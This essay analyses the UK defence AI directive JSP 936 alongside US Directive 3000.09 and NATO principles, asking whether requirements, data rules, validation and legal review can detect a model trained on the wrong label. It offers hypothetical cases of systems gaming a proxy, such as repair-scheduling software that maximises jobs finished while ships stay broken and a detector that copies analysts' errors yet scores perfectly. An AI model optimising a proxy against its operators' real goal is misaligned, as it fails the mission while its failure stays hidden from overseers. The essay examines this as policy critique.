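With ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement down to the code. Suppose an alarm must sound when a lorry heavier than 20 tonnes reaches a gate. The engineers write a program that reads the weighbridge, compares the reading with 20,000 kilograms and switches on a siren if the weight is over the limit, and an inspector can check each step. Nobody can write such steps for identifying hostile vehicles, so contractors train a model on examples instead. Clause 139 of JSP 936 acknowledges that machine learning often breaks this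 link between requirements and code, which makes it hard to ensure that a system meets its requirements.

The directive addresses this problem mainly through clause 144, which requires the project to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. At the air base, this could expose the wrong training target. If the requirement is to identify hostile vehicles, the contractor has to argue that the analysts' flags record hostility well enough, and a reviewer can demand evidence. But if the requirement is to match the flags on 95% of footage, the same model meets the requirement's intent.

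Officials have a reason to choose the second wording. Clause 148 recommends that every requirement come with a way to demonstrate it. The contractor can easily demonstrate agreement with the flags, but nobody may ever learn which vehicles were hostile. Pressure for testable requirements can therefore lead officials to write a proxy into the specification, and later tests will not check it against the goal.

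Several other clauses bear on the problem:

| Clause | What the project has to do | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | Justify the performance measures used to optimise the design | No |
| 153 | Show that the design suits expected operations, not just the training and test data | No |
| 157 | Show that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | No |
| 158 | Keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification | Yes |
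| 163 | Take care to validate synthetic data from the perspective of the AI | No |
| 170 | Verify and validate the system across its intended operating conditions | Yes |
| 180 | Monitor performance in use | Yes |

Clause 152 comes closest to addressing the proxy directly. A contractor who has to explain why the model was optimised to match analysts' flags will have to record that weakness in writing. But the directive sets no standard for a good justification, so the contractor might answer only that the flags were available. Clause 153 warns against tuning a design to its training and test data, and gives avoiding overfitting as an example of good evidence. But a model that does not overfit can still learn to copy the analysts.

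### Good data with the wrong labels

The air base's footage could have all four properties in clause 157. It is relevant if it comes from the base, complete if it covers every road and season, and balanced if it includes enough rare vehicles. The directive's examples of accuracy are sensors that match those on the final system and objects that people have outlined and labelled correctly. Anyone can check the label "lorry" by looking at the picture, but they cannot check the label "hostile" that way.

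Over-representing rare classes, as clause 157 suggests, also needs care because it inflates the model's scores for those classes. Suppose half the training examples are hostile, but only one vehicle in 10,000 at the gate is. If the model gives a vehicle a 90% chance of being hostile, the odds are 9 to 1 under the training balance but 9 to 9,999 at the gate, or about 0.09%. The contractor can correct the scores with this arithmetic, but guards who relied on the raw score would overestimate the chance that the vehicle was hostile a thousandfold.

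The data clauses work better against faults in substitute data. Footage of actors on a desert range would probably fail the relevance test. Clause 163 warns that AI can "cue on different features" of synthetic data than a person would, much as the radar networks identified vehicles by the ground around them.

Clause 158 requires three separate datasets, but separating them does not help if the same analysts label all three, because a model that copies the analysts' mistakes will get a perfect score on each.

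### What validation would have to measure

JSP 936 distinguishes verification, which shows that a system meets its requirements, from validation, which shows that it meets its users' needs. Validation should reveal a wrong training target. Clause 170 requires validation and specifies the conditions to test, including realistic edge cases, but it does not specify which outcome to measure. A team could therefore test the vehicle detector in fog, at night and in heavy traffic, and each time measure how often it agreed with an analyst.

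The directive also lets projects compare a system with the people it replaces. If a project treats the analysts' flags as the truth, the analysts score 100% by definition, and the comparison cannot measure how many attackers they miss.

Clause 60 accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision, and relies on tests of overall performance instead. This is reasonable if the tests measure the goal. In the pneumonia study, however, the predictions were accurate, and researchers found the dangerous rule about asthma because they could read it. Monitoring the system in use is also no substitute if guards search only the vehicles that the software flags, because the records will not show which vehicles it missed.

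JSP 936 therefore gives reviewers several chances to question a label, but no method for showing that the label represents the goal. It could require each project to describe how the system might fail at its goal even when the label is right, and to name an independent outcome that would reveal the failure.

Reviewers may also lack access to the labels. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from an American think tank, points out that the ministry's standard contract terms were designed for patents and technical documents, not for training data or model weights. The brief also describes the AI Model Arena, a ministry pilot that tests models in realistic missions with adversarial conditions instead of on fixed benchmarks. Such tests should help reveal models that fail in unfamiliar conditions, but testers still need to know the true outcome to score them.

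The ministry calls the directive an "aiming point", and projects that cannot comply with a clause may adapt it if they assess and manage the extra risk. The ministry promised to review the text at least every two years, so a review was due by about November 2026. The CSIS brief still treats JSP 936 as the governing directive. Part 2, which contains the guidance, exists but is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for AI ethics cards made with Dstl. The page describes it as a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, but outsiders cannot check whether it explains how to test a label.

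### The 2022 principles

JSP 936 puts into practice five principles from *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy statement that the ministry published in June 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the government unit that helped to write the principles, describes that work in *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022).

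Defence rules treat unintended consequences mainly as side effects. The people responsible for a system must assess its effects on humans and reduce the risk of unexpected biases or harms. But a proxy can fail without such side effects. Suppose software that plans ship repairs learns to maximise the number of jobs finished. It schedules hundreds of small jobs while broken engines wait, so fewer ships can sail, even though nobody suffers discrimination or injury.

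The reliability principle fits this case better, especially as JSP 936 interprets it. Reliable behaviour must meet "the intended outcomes" within acceptable limits. If the navy has defined the intended outcome as ships ready to sail, the repair software does not meet the principle.

### American rules and NATO's principles

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires tests to confirm that any AI in a weapon is robust "according to design requirements". Such tests would not expose a mistake in the requirements themselves. But the directive also requires evidence that weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. A detector that failed as soon as attackers switched from lorries to taxis would not meet that standard.

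Under the directive, a failure includes an inability to perform "as intended or designed", so a weapon can meet its specification and still count as a failure. The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This clearly applies if a weapon mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. It applies less clearly if a commander approves a strike on a particular man because software wrongly identified him as a courier, since the commander did intend to strike that man.

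The directive requires three senior officials to approve autonomous weapons, outside a few exempt categories, before formal development and again before use. A substantial change in the targets, the environment or the enemy's expected countermeasures requires a new review, which gives officials a chance to notice that the training data came from different conditions. The directive covers only weapons, so it may not apply to software that only recommends targets, whereas JSP 936 expressly includes decision support.

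American testing policy has since moved in two directions. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, recommends involving testers early and evaluating continually so that the finished system "aligns with operational goals". It also emphasises testable requirements, which, for the reason given above, can favour a proxy. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its staff by about half. Under Directive 3000.09, that office judges whether the weapons it oversees have passed rigorous tests in realistic conditions.

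In June 2026, President Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. The order gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, so parts of the 2023 text may have changed. By July, a Senate panel had approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval alone does not make them law.

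The Just Security article describes a gap the update could close. A commander may send semi-autonomous drones against a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. If the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks. If they do, being a tank in that area becomes a proxy for being one of the tanks the commander chose.

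In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI that closely resemble the American principles reproduced in Directive 3000.09. Both sets call for testing within well-defined uses and for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences. Neither includes a way to detect that a system is pursuing the wrong target when nobody has recorded the goal. A NATO review board has been developing a certification standard that could add this detail.

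### What a legal review examines

Countries that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, including Britain, must review whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but its Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before use.

Lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. They consider its normal or expected use. A commander must still decide whether each attack is lawful.

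Lawyers reviewing a weapon that recognises its own targets depend on test results. Suppose testers report that the weapon chose correctly in 97 of 100 trials. If they put real tanks and buses on a range, this is evidence that the weapon can tell them apart, but if they compared its choices with analysts' labels on old images, it is evidence that the weapon agrees with the analysts. A lawyer who does not ask which test they used could approve the weapon based on a proxy for its ability to recognise targets.

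A legal review also does not measure military value, so a weapon could pass even if it selected lawful targets because they were easy to hit rather than because they were militarily important.

### Whether the requirements help or delay

Supporters argue that clear requirements speed up adoption. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) attributes the US military's slow adoption of many potential AI systems partly to uncertainty about testing and assurance. It proposes that developers make explicit claims about each system and support them with evidence. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revised Directive 3000.09 had turned a vague review into a clear procedure without adding major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted more restraint, including transparent reviews and limited use of waivers for urgent military need.

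The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the first year of JSP 936, says the directive has given development teams more confidence. It argues that poor assurance can lead armed forces to use systems before they are safe, or too late. But the report relies on statements from the organisations applying the directive, and does not compare systems built with and without it. It also says the work of turning the policy into guidance for specific uses is unfinished.

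The British Army warns in the same report that governance "should not be overly bureaucratic". In April 2026, Britain opened a three-month route for buying software and AI. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award. That average covers the whole award process, so it does not show how much delay AI testing causes.

The need for frequent updates is a better argument for faster qualification. CSIS cites a 2025 European Defence Agency finding that military models need updates too often for the full qualification process to be repeated each time. The brief recommends a faster route for routine retraining and full checks for major changes, such as a new setting. A new training label should also count as a major change, because it can alter what the model is optimised for even if nothing else changes.

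American officials have pressed to speed up work on defences against drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson as saying the task force responsible would not tolerate "a slow-moving bureaucracy" while the threat was changing so quickly.

The harm from skipping a test depends heavily on how long a fault would go unnoticed. Suppose ten drones attack each week. The existing defence stops four, a sound new one would stop six, and a faulty new one would stop two. If the new defence is sound, delaying it for an eight-week test lets 16 extra drones through. If it is faulty, skipping the test and using it for a year lets 104 extra drones through. A test that always found the fault would then be worthwhile if the chance of a fault were above about 13%. If crews would notice the fault and withdraw the system after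 four weeks, only eight extra drones would get through, and the chance would have to be above about 67%.

Crews usually find out when a drone gets through, so there is a reasonable case for using anti-drone defences early and correcting them in service. The case is much weaker for software that picks out hostile drivers or couriers, because its mistakes can stay hidden for years. If nobody tests the label before that software enters service, its users may never discover that the label was wrong.
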